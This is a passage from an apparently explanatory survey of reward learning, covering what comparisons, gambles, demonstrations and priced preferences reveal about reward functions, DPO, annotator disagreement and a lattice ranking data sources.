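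Measuring the frequencies takes many repeated choices. If h is worth 10, the person mistakenly prefers m about once in 400 comparisons, and if h is worth 7, about once in 21. One answer, or even ten, will usually look the same in both cases. The theorems assume that the person compares every pair many times. In practice, a learner can fit one reward function to answers about many different pairs, so that comparisons of similar clips replace repeated comparisons of the same clips. The result then depends on the learner's assumptions about which clips are similar.

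### Choices between gambles

Someone who never makes mistakes can still reveal how large the differences are if their choices involve chance. In the example, we could ask them to choose between m for certain and an even chance of h or l. They take the gamble if h is worth 10, because the gamble's expected return is 5, but they take m if h is worth 7, because the expected return is then only 3.5.

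By varying the odds, we can find the gamble between h and l that is exactly as good as m. If h is worth 10, that gamble gives a 40% chance of h and a 60% chance of l. If h is worth 7, it gives a 4/7 chance of h, or about 57%. Each well-chosen question halves the range in which this probability can lie, so ten are enough to find it to within 0.001. Observing a few rare mistakes would take hundreds of repeated choices.

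John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made choices of this kind the basis of modern utility theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few consistency conditions, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. The preferences determine this function except for its scale and an added constant, much as a temperature scale is fixed except for the size of a degree and the position of zero.

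Skalse and colleagues apply this result to lotteries over trajectories, with the return as the utility. The person's preferences determine the return function G up to replacing it with cG − k, where c is positive. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies all returns by c, and k-initial potential shaping then subtracts k from every return. The preferences therefore determine R up to positive linear scaling, k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions. Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories leave the same ambiguity when β is unknown.

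The result assumes that people value a gamble by its expected return, but they may not. Skalse and Abate point out that most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000.

It also assumes that people compare trajectories from different initial states. Shaping that differs between starts can change such comparisons. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that if two lotteries have different distributions of starting states, some potential function reverses the preference between them. If people only compare behaviour from the same start, all potential shaping goes undetected, but such shaping doesn't affect the policy order.

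A choice between gambles is different from a choice between their outcomes. Suppose we run "risky" and "safe" once each and ask the person which result is better. "Risky" is equally likely to produce h or l, and the person prefers its result only when it produces h. They therefore choose it half the time, whether h is worth 10, 7 or a million.

| What the person chooses between | If h is worth 10 | If h is worth 7 |
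|---|---|---|
| h and m, no mistakes | always h | always h |
| h and m, Boltzmann with β = 1 | h 99.75% of the time | h 95.3% of the time |
| An even chance of h or l, and m for certain, no mistakes | the gamble | m |
| One outcome of "risky" and one of "safe", no mistakes | "risky" half the time | "risky" half the time |

Counting wins between sampled outcomes can fail to produce a ranking. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) gives an example with three policies. Policy A earns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.01. Policy B always earns 0.02. Policy C earns 0.5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. B beats A 80% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and A beats C 52% of the time, so the wins form a cycle.

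Ranking the policies by expected reward gives no circle, since C earns 0.3 on average, A earns 0.208 and B earns 0.02. A wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with C, but most of those wins are by a reward difference of only 0.01, while all of C's wins are by 0.49. The circle would disappear if the probability of preferring an outcome rose linearly with the difference in reward, because the average over outcomes would then depend only on the difference in expected reward. It would also disappear if each policy had only one possible outcome.

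### Clips of equal length

The theorem about Boltzmann comparisons of fragments allows people to compare any two fragments, including a single step with an empty fragment. Experiments rarely include such comparisons. In the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues that popularised this approach, people compared short clips of equal length. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses comparisons between segments of the same length L, in its case to train simulated robots. It uses the Bradley-Terry model and adds up the rewards in each segment without discounting.

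Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons cannot uniquely identify the true reward, and say that they do not reveal its scale. In their experiments, a program that knows the true reward makes the comparisons. If such a program always picks the segment with the higher return, it makes no mistakes from which to infer how large the differences in return are. The Bradley-Terry model then fits the answers better the more the learner scales up its rewards, so the size of the learned rewards depends on when training stops and how the method limits it.

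Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't reveal a constant c added to every reward, even if the person makes Boltzmann mistakes and the learner knows β. The constant raises each clip's total by cL, where L is the clip's length, so the difference between the two totals stays the same. With discounting, both totals rise by c(1 + γ + … + γᴸ⁻¹), which also cancels. If one clip were a step longer than the other, the constant would no longer cancel and the person's choices would reveal it.

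The constant doesn't change the order of policies in a task that never ends, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). Nor does it change the order if every episode has the same number of steps, as when people compare single answers to the same question and each answer counts as one step. But if the agent's behaviour determines when an episode ends, the constant changes how much the agent gains by continuing.

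Suppose a robot has to leave a building, and the episode ends when it gets out. Each step towards the exit has a true reward of −1, and each step in a circle has a true reward of −2. The exit is five steps away and γ is 0.9. Leaving directly returns −4.1 and circling forever returns −20, so the robot should leave.

Now suppose the learner gets every difference right but adds 3 to every reward, so that a step towards the exit earns 2 and a step in a circle earns 1. For any two equally long clips from inside the building, the learned reward predicts the same choice probabilities as the true reward. But leaving directly now returns 8.2 and circling forever returns 10, so an agent trained on the learned reward would never leave the building. This happens even though the learned reward fits unlimited data perfectly and correctly ranks a step towards the exit above a step in a circle.

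An error in the other direction can make an agent end the episode too early. If a walking robot should earn 1 for every step it stays upright, but the learned reward is −1 for every step, the robot does best by falling over at once.

Adding a constant to the reward is not potential shaping in a task with terminal states, because the potential must be zero in those states. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats reward functions that differ by potential shaping as equivalent, and it imposes the same restriction on the potential for tasks with a finite horizon.

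Clips that continue past the end of an episode could reveal the constant. For example, one ten-step clip could show the robot leaving the building in five steps, after which nothing happens, and another could show it moving in a circle for all ten. The true rewards add up to −5 for the first clip and −20 for the second, so a Boltzmann person with β = 1 would almost always prefer the first. The learned rewards add up to 10 for both, so the model predicts that the person would choose each clip half the time. This works only if the learner fixes the reward after the end of the episode at zero and the person also treats those steps as worth nothing.

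## What do preferences between language-model answers reveal?

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers from a language model, then picks the better answer. We can treat this as a decision problem with a single step, where the prompt x is the starting state and the answer y is the action. The reward is a function r(x, y), and the policy π(y | x) is the language model, which gives each possible answer a probability.

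People rarely compare answers to different prompts, since it would be odd to ask whether a lively poem is better than accurate medical advice. As a result, the data leave one number undetermined for each prompt, a constant that can be added to the reward of every answer to that prompt.

### One free number per prompt

Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ as an answer to x are

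r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same number c(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x leaves the difference in reward between any two of those answers unchanged, and no other change to the reward does. To see why, suppose r and r′ predict the same choices, and let y₀ be any fixed answer to x. Then r′(x, y) − r′(x, y₀) = r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) for every y, so r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) = r′(x, y₀) − r(x, y₀). Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore determine the reward up to an arbitrary function of the prompt. Adding c(x) is potential shaping with Φ(x) = −c(x). The potential can differ between prompts, which are the starting states, because nobody compares answers to different prompts.

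As with other Boltzmann comparisons, the learner has to know how people make mistakes, and if it doesn't know β, it also can't recover the scale of the reward. The comparisons must also link all the answers to a prompt, either directly or through other answers. If people compare A with B and B with C, the learner can add the two differences to get the gap between A and C. But if people only compare A with B and C with D, the prompt has two free numbers, one for each pair, instead of one.

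In this example with two prompts, the learned reward is the true reward with 4 subtracted from both medical answers.

| Prompt and answer | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question, accurate answer | 5 | 1 |
| Medical question, vague answer | 3 | −1 |
| Request for a poem, lively poem | 2 | 2 |
| Request for a poem, dull poem | 0 | 0 |

The two answers to each prompt differ in reward by 2 under either function, so both functions predict that people choose the better answer 88% of the time.

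### Uses that tolerate the shift, and uses that don't

A program that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score makes the same choice under both functions. Both functions also order policies the same way, because potential shaping never changes that order. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that only such shifts and positive scaling preserve the order of all language models. This result is the one-step case of the theorem by Skalse and Abate.

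Developers usually don't let training maximise the reward without limit. They add a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is the model before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy is then

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/λ), so the policy stays the same.

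The shift does matter when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose a developer wants to keep the two highest-scoring of the four answers as training data. Using the true reward, the developer would keep both medical answers, but using the learned reward, they would keep the lively poem and the accurate medical answer. If the developer instead accepted answers using a fixed threshold of 2.5, they would accept both medical answers under the true reward and none of the four under the learned reward.

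The usual test of a reward model can't detect this problem because it checks only whether the model correctly ranks pairs of answers to the same prompt. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model scores the preferred and rejected answers 101 and 100 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but if we draw a preferred answer and a rejected answer independently from the two prompts, the preferred one scores higher only three times out of four.

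Comparisons don't guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts, but they may be anyway. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this with six public reward models, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. They pooled four answers to each of 378 prompts and, for each model, kept the 30% with the highest scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, people had rated the kept answers between 3.20 and 3.33 on average, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool.

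The researchers then adjusted each score by subtracting the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This doesn't change how the answers to a prompt are ranked, yet the average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models. It fell by between 0.15 and 0.33 points for the three models trained on comparisons, so their original scores contained useful information that their training objective didn't require. This is likely because one network scores the answers to every prompt, and what it learns about good answers to one prompt carries over to others.

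This fortunate side effect has limits. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the data kept 26–35% in the other half but 46–60% in a different dataset.

Ratings can determine the free number, because a model trained to predict them is penalised if its average score for a prompt differs from the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with and without this part of the penalty. At the larger of two sizes, the models trained with it selected answers that people had rated 0.118 points higher, even though they ranked pairs within prompts slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). In a preliminary test, training language models on better-selected data did not improve them, so the practical benefit is still uncertain.

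Xu and colleagues instead fix the free number by convention. Their method pushes the average score of each labelled pair towards zero, which would give the better and worse answers in the table scores of 1 and −1 for both prompts. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to predict whether a particular user would like an answer better than a typical alternative to the same prompt. It would be a poor way to choose the best answers across prompts, because it gives the lively poem the same score as the accurate medical advice.

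### How direct preference optimisation uses the ambiguity

Developers often fit a reward model to people's choices first and then train the language model on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. They solved the formula for the best KL-regularised policy for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

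Z(x) is hard to compute, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But λ log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers. The log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ are therefore

λ log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − λ log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)].

This expression contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts π until these log-odds fit the choices in the data, and the fitted π is already the trained policy.

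Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, which is the ambiguity derived above. Each equivalence class has exactly one member for which Z(x) = 1 at every prompt, and DPO learns that one. DPO can therefore represent every equivalence class, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability.

In the two-prompt example, suppose the reference model gives each answer to a prompt probability 1/2 and λ is 1. The trained policy then picks the better answer with probability 0.88. The implied reward is log(0.88/0.5), or about 0.57, for the better answer and about −1.43 for the worse one. These values are the same for both prompts, although the true rewards are 5 and 3 for one and 2 and 0 for the other. DPO's implied rewards are suitable for training the policy, but not for comparing the quality of answers across prompts.

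Setting Z(x) to 1 is the same kind of choice as setting ν = 0 in the recipe by Cao and colleagues, except that DPO measures log-probabilities relative to the reference model.

### Annotators who disagree

When annotators have different reward functions, their combined choices may not fit a Bradley-Terry model with any single reward function. Suppose half the annotators assign rewards of 4, 2 and 0 to answers A, B and C, and the other half think all three are equally good. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. Together they prefer A to B 69% of the time, B to C 69% of the time, and A to C 74% of the time. The log-odds are 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. With a single reward function, the first two would add up to the third, but they add up to 1.60.

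*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the error of a fitted score into several parts. One of them, the "triangle-curl", is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Otherwise, under some assumptions about how extreme the preferences are, a larger network can't remove the error.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if no reward function fits the preferences, a learner given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average.

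At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer actually gets. If the model predicted too few wins for A, raising A's score would improve the fit. The predicted number of wins rises with an answer's score, so the answer with more wins has the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a best fit exists, and this doesn't change the order.

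Annotators can therefore gain by lying. Suppose 60% of them prefer A to B, 40% prefer B to A, and everyone thinks C is worst. A's win rates against the other two answers total 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and B's total 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so A gets the highest score. If the 40% falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's total drops to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and B gets the highest score.

Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, most of whom come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose they are 80% of users and value other content 1 point more than grant information, while the remaining 20% value grant information 20 points more than other content. If nobody makes mistakes, 80% of choices favour the other content, even though grant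 information is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points more on average.

If the low-income students valued the information at only 2 points, it would be worth 0.4 points less than the other content, yet the choices would be identical, so no algorithm could use them to tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited pooled comparisons don't always determine which answer has the highest average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for DPO, whose policy also follows the Borda count.

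Recording who made each choice would reveal the two groups, but not how much each group cares, unless their mistakes provide that information. It is also not obvious that a developer should maximise average utility, since this gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

Disagreement is less harmful when it resembles random noise. If people's deviations from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, the learned order matches the order of average utilities, except for some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because the deviations depend on whether the answer mentions the grant.

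Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the criterion people use to judge answers as well as who they are. In one public dataset, annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on both halves, then tested them on "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness gave the harmful answer the higher score for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the one trained on both.

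They then trained models that predict a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of a single score. Judging answers by the low end of the range reduced the rate to 13% in the better of two versions. That version identified the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model trained on both halves.

### What a split vote can mean

If annotators split evenly on every pair among answers A, B and C, half of them might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. They could also all have no preference and pick at random. Pairwise choices look the same in both cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, from forcing them to choose when they would rather not, or from both.

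Asking annotators for more than a choice between two answers can help separate the two cases. If each annotator ranks all three answers, only two of the six possible rankings appear in the first case, while all six appear in the second. A "no preference" button would also separate the cases if people used it honestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work in which Chidambaram and colleagues argue for such feedback on the grounds that two-way choices can mix up the preferences of different groups.

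Even one person can have trouble choosing between two answers when one is better in some respects and worse in others. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four responses: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The paper concerns trajectories, but one could collect the same responses for chatbot answers.

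Their model gives each option a separate utility for each of d objectives, where d is known. Let δ be the list of differences in utility between the two options. The model assigns a score to each response, and the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its score:

- "first is better" scores half the sum of δ
- "second is better" scores minus half the sum of δ
- "equally good" scores a constant α
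- "incomparable" scores γ√d times the standard deviation of δ, plus a constant β.

The last score is high when the objectives conflict. For example, with two objectives and α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the person prefers the first option with probability 0.84 if it is 3 points better on both. If it is 3 points better on one and 3 points worse on the other, they call the options incomparable with probability 0.94.

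The responses depend on δ only through its sum and standard deviation, which leaves more ambiguity than a single reward does. With two objectives, swapping them changes neither quantity, so the data can't show which is helpfulness and which is harmlessness. With three, the data may not show whether one option is better on every objective. Suppose each utility is replaced with twice the option's average utility minus the original. A difference of (5, 0.5, 0.5) then becomes (−1, 3.5, 3.5), with the same sum and standard deviation. The first option was better on every objective and is now worse on one, but the model predicts exactly the same responses. A developer looking for the answers that no other answer beats on every objective could therefore get the wrong set, even with unlimited data.

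Learning is also harder with two or more objectives. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that handles extreme cases sensibly has a convex training loss in this setting, so an algorithm may stop at a fit that isn't the best one.

### Asking how much better an answer is

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues that choices between answers are the wrong kind of data for training language models. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another writes better poems. Two developers could agree on which answer to each prompt is better but want different models because they disagree on which prompt matters more. If neither made errors, their choices would be identical, so no algorithm that uses only those choices can satisfy both.

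The problem arises only if the developer can't have both improvements. A model that could give the best answer to every prompt would satisfy both developers. In practice, training involves trade-offs, because networks have limited capacity and the KL penalty limits how far they can move from the reference model. In one DPO run, 27% of the tracked validation prompts had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the average loss fell.

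The Bradley-Terry model avoids the impossibility result by estimating the size of a difference from how often people make mistakes. But people may notice an obvious spelling error as reliably as dangerous medical advice, in which case the model gives both the same importance. Real datasets also usually contain only one judgement of each pair, which isn't enough to measure how often people make mistakes on that pair.

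The paper proposes asking annotators instead how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these prices and said it took 6–10% longer than only choosing an answer. The learner fits the difference in reward between the two answers to the price, so it doesn't need to infer the strength of a preference from annotators' mistakes. However, the data still allow a different constant to be added to the rewards for each prompt, because each price compares two answers to the same prompt.

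In one experiment, annotators compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. A version of DPO trained on prices favoured the model the annotators preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. With simulated annotators, the average reward was 50% higher, but the simulated prices were exact, and real people's prices would not be.

The gains were smaller when the researchers trained a full chatbot model on the real prices. This model preferred the right answer in 51.6% of held-out pairs, against 51.1% for ordinary DPO. When they weighted each pair by its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on differences of style, as one would expect if prices direct training towards more important differences.

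Developers have mostly avoided numerical feedback because they worry that it is noisy, tiring to give and hard to calibrate between people. The extra time it takes seems minor, although that estimate comes from five annotators' impressions. Calibration is a more serious problem. The researchers divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, so someone who cares little about any of the answers counts as much as someone who cares a great deal. For the students in the Pell Grant example, this would discard some of the information the prices were meant to provide. The prices are also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay them.

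A comparison needs no such adjustment, because a generous judge and a harsh one can still agree on which of two answers is better. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from two systems, pairs of judges agreed 65% of the time if the systems were similarly good and 87% of the time if one was much worse. Judges thus disagreed more when choosing the wrong system would have mattered less.

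## How do the data sources rank, and which uses can each support?

Every data source leaves some changes to the reward undetected, but for every use, some changes make no difference. A source is good enough for a use if none of the changes it leaves undetected affect that use. The table applies this test to three targets: the full reward, the policy order and the set of optimal policies. The last column gives the strongest target that the source determines in every environment and for every true reward.

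The table assumes unlimited data, a learner that knows how people produce the data (including β), and an agent that will act in the same environment the data came from. It also assumes that the agent can reach every state, so the only unreachable transitions are the impossible ones.

| Source | Determines R up to | Strongest target always secured |
|---|---|---|
| Returns of fragments | mask of impossible transitions | full reward, on possible transitions |
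| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | mask of impossible transitions | full reward, on possible transitions |
| Returns of whole trajectories | zero-initial shaping, mask of unreachable transitions | policy order |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | k-initial shaping, mask of unreachable transitions | policy order |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | k-initial shaping, positive scaling, mask of unreachable transitions | policy order |
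| Q-values | S′-redistribution | policy order |
| Advantages | shaping, S′-redistribution | policy order |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | shaping, S′-redistribution | policy order |
| Optimal policy that takes every optimal action | optimality-preserving transformations | optimal policies |
| Error-free order of fragments | at least positive scaling, at most zero-preserving monotonic transformations, plus a mask of impossible transitions | none |
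| Error-free order of whole trajectories | at least k-initial shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions; more in some environments | none |

The middle column comes from the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, and the last column follows from it. Skalse and Abate showed that shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling are the only changes to a reward function that preserve the policy order. A source therefore determines the policy order if its row contains only changes of these kinds. Skalse proves that optimal policies do this only in an environment with one state and two actions, where just three policy orders are possible: the first action is better, the second is better, or they tie.

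Some common kinds of feedback reveal less about the reward than the row they most resemble. Error-free ratings on a five-point scale don't always determine even the optimal policies, and neither do Boltzmann comparisons between clips of equal length if the agent can decide when an episode ends. Trajectories from an optimal demonstrator determine optimal behaviour only from the usual starting states. Boltzmann comparisons between answers to the same prompt do determine the order of policies.

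### What error-free comparisons can secure

The last two rows of the table are marked "none" because outcomes can depend on chance. In the four-outcome example, error-free answers don't reveal whether "risky" or "safe" is the best action.

If the agent's actions have no random outcomes, error-free comparisons of whole trajectories determine the optimal policies. When two trajectories share their first n steps and then separate, the shared steps add the same amount to both returns, and the discount multiplies both continuations by γⁿ, so the trajectory with the better continuation is better. The comparisons therefore reveal the best continuations from every reachable state. Without randomness, an action is optimal in a state exactly when one of the best continuations from that state begins with it. Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments also determine the optimal policies, except when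 two returns become equal only in the limit.

Even then, the comparisons don't determine the order of policies. Suppose the agent can choose h, m or w directly, with m worth 4 and w worth 1. A policy that tosses a coin between h and w is better than choosing m if h is worth 10 (5.5 against 4), but worse if h is worth 6 (3.5 against 4). In both cases the outcomes have the same order, with h best and w worst.

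Error-free comparisons determine the policy order under the conditions of the theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, which include comparing every imaginable trajectory, but not in general. Optimal policies are therefore not the only source that can leave the policy order undetermined.

### How to read the partial order

Skalse and colleagues arrange the sources and uses in a diagram, which they call the reward learning lattice. A path of arrows from X to Y means that X ≤ Y, so X is no more ambiguous than Y. They had not yet characterised the policy order, but the later theorem shows where it belongs. Two of the paths then run as follows:

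- returns of fragments ≤ returns of whole trajectories ≤ Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories ≤ preferences between lotteries ≤ policy order ≤ optimal policies
- returns of fragments ≤ Q-values ≤ Boltzmann-rational policy ≤ policy order ≤ optimal policies

Each item contains enough information to compute everything to its right. There are also links between the two paths. For example, Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories are less ambiguous than a Boltzmann-rational policy, because k-initial shaping is a kind of shaping and the mask is a kind of S′-redistribution. Someone with unlimited comparisons of this kind could therefore work out exactly how a Boltzmann-rational expert would behave without seeing any demonstrations.

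A source f suffices for a use u exactly when f ≤ u. Otherwise, there are two reward functions that produce the same data but require different answers, so whatever algorithm the learner uses, its answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

A source suffices in this sense only if it works for every possible true reward, but a source that fails this test may still be enough in a particular case. If the outcomes in the example ranked h, l, m, w instead of h, m, w, l, both possible results of "risky" would be better than m and w, so error-free comparisons would prove that "risky" is best.

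Optimal policies are the last and least informative source on both paths, but they are also the easiest use to support. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most sources is harmless if the goal is to compute an optimal policy and deploy it in the same environment, but they stress error-free comparisons as an exception.

Two data sources can also leave the same ambiguity about the reward function even when the data differ. Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators often behave differently, but because their policies leave the same ambiguity, we can compute either policy from the other. Given the Boltzmann-rational policy, for example, we can pick any reward function that produces it and calculate the MCE policy for that function.

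Skalse later drew a smaller diagram for inverse reinforcement learning alone. All its items lie on a single line, but Skalse noted that this doesn't happen in general. For instance, Q-values and the returns of whole trajectories can't be ranked against each other.

The order also does not measure how much less ambiguous one source is than another. A strictly less ambiguous source may reveal one more number, such as the scale of the reward, or thousands more.

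### When training stops short of the best policy

An agent that reliably found an optimal policy would only need to know which policies are optimal. But training may stop early, or the agent's network may be too small to represent an optimal policy.

A reward function that is right only about the optimal policies can be badly wrong about all the others. In the four-outcome example, a learner that has seen only optimal demonstrations might learn expected rewards of 5 for "risky", 0 for "safe" and 4.9 for "wait". If training ends with an agent that always waits, its return under the learned reward is 98% of the way from the worst policy's return to the best's. But the true expected rewards are 5, 4 and 1, so the agent's true return is 1, the lowest possible.

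This can't happen if the learned reward has the right policy order. Two reward functions with the same policy order satisfy J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some positive a, so a policy that is 98% of the way from worst to best under one is also 98% of the way under the other.

Skalse's measure of the harm from a wrong reward reflects the same concern. It measures how much true return we could lose by switching from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high. In the example, switching from "safe" to "wait" raises the learned return by 4.9 and lowers the true return by 3. A measure based only on the final optimum would miss this loss.

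Two reward functions with the same policy order may still produce different agents after the same amount of training, because shaping can make rewards arrive sooner or later along a trajectory, which affects how quickly an algorithm learns. But if the learned reward has the right policy order, it will correctly show how far each agent is from optimal.

### Uses that need more than the policy order

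Most rows of the table end in "policy order", but the sources in those rows don't all support the same uses. Some uses depend on the reward's scale or zero point, which only some of the sources reveal.

| Source | Rank policies | Train with a fixed entropy bonus | Predict expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of whole trajectories | yes | yes | yes |
| Q-values | yes | yes | yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | yes | yes | no |
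| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | yes | yes | no |
| Preferences between lotteries | yes | no | no |

Training with an entropy bonus produces the MCE policy, which depends on the size of the rewards relative to the weight of the bonus. A learner that has only preferences between lotteries might double every reward by mistake, and with β = 1 the agent would then take "risky" 88% of the time instead of 72%. This error matters less if the developer adjusts the bonus's weight based on the agent's behavior.

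Predicting the expected return requires the zero point as well. Suppose the best policy in the example is worth 5 and running the agent costs 2, so running it is worthwhile. A reward function learned from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator might include shaping with Φ(start) = 4, which lowers every return by 4. The best policy would then appear to be worth 1, less than the cost of running the agent. The learned reward still ranks all the policies correctly, but that ranking doesn't include the option of not running the agent.

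Learning what a person values may require knowing the reward of every possible transition. Returns and Boltzmann comparisons of fragments are the only single sources in the classification that always provide this.

### Combining sources

If no single source is enough, a learner can combine several. Skalse and colleagues note growing interest in this approach and cite *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) as an example. Other researchers had already combined demonstrations with preferences, partly hoping that each would supply information the other lacked.

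Whether this hope is justified depends on how the two sources compare in the partial order. Let (f, g) be the combined source that reports both f(R) and g(R). It separates two reward functions whenever f or g does. Skalse and colleagues prove that if f and g are incomparable, the combination is strictly less ambiguous than either. Since f is not ≤ g, g separates some pair of reward functions that f does not, so the combination is strictly less ambiguous than f. The same argument with f and g exchanged shows that it is also strictly less ambiguous than g.

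If f ≤ g, adding g to f gives the learner no new information about the reward in this idealised setting, because it can already compute g(R) from f(R). For example, a learner that knows the exact return of every whole trajectory learns nothing more about the reward from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. With limited data or an imperfect model of people's behaviour, a second source might still help, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

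Q-values and the returns of whole trajectories show how much a good combination can achieve. Q-values can't detect S′-redistribution, and whole-trajectory returns can't detect zero-initial shaping. Suppose R and R′ agree on both. Because the returns agree, there is a potential Φ such that, on every reachable transition,

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Because the Q-values agree, the expected reward of every state-action pair is also the same under R and R′. The added term must therefore average to zero over the next state, which means

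Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S′)]

for every reachable state s and every action. Now take the reachable state where Φ is furthest from zero, and call that distance M. The average of Φ over the next states can't be further from zero than M, so the equation gives M ≤ γM. Since γ is less than 1, M must be zero. Φ is then zero in every reachable state, and R′ equals R on every reachable transition.

Each source alone determines only the order of policies, but the two together determine the full reward wherever the agent can go. If every state is reachable, the two sources are as informative as the returns of all fragments, without anyone having to score fragments.

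The last step never used the fact that Φ is zero at the initial states. Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories can therefore replace the returns, since the unknown constant k disappears along with the rest of Φ. Preferences between lotteries work too, unless all policies are equally good. They leave open a scale c as well as a potential, so matching Q-values require

(1 − c) · r(s, a) = γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s),

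where r(s, a) is the expected reward. If c were not 1, the expected rewards would consist entirely of a shaping term, and no policy could be better than another. Otherwise c must be 1, and Φ is zero as before.

A combination can also be strictly less ambiguous than its parts and still not reach a stronger target. In the four-outcome example, error-free comparisons show that the outcomes rank h, m, w, l, and an optimal demonstrator shows that "risky" is the best action. The two sources are incomparable because the demonstrator rules out a reward of 7 for h, which the comparisons allow, and the comparisons rule out a reward function that ranks w above m, which the demonstrator allows. But Rival 2, which lowers m from 4 to 2, fits both sources. It misranks "safe" against a coin toss between "risky" and "wait", so the policy order remains unknown. Asking the person to choose between those two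 options would rule out Rival 2.

Skalse and colleagues observe that most data sources have similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment, which limits how much combining them can help. They suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity further.

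## Does a learned reward still work when the environment changes?

People often learn a reward function in one environment and use it in another. A robotics team may collect data in a simulator whose physics differ slightly from reality, or a company may learn from drivers in one city and deploy its cars in another. This is one of the main reasons to learn a reward function, because a program that only copies a demonstrator's actions can't adjust when those actions have different effects. But much of the previous section's ranking of data sources holds only if the agent acts in the environment that produced the data.

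### When actions have new effects

Suppose a learner in the four-outcome example infers from demonstrations a reward of 0 for h and 10 for l, the reverse of the true reward. The inferred reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, because "risky" leads to h and l equally often and is worth 5 under either reward. If the environment then changes so that "risky" reaches h with probability 0.9, its true value becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, but its learned value becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore takes "safe" and earns 4, although "risky" would earn 9 on average.

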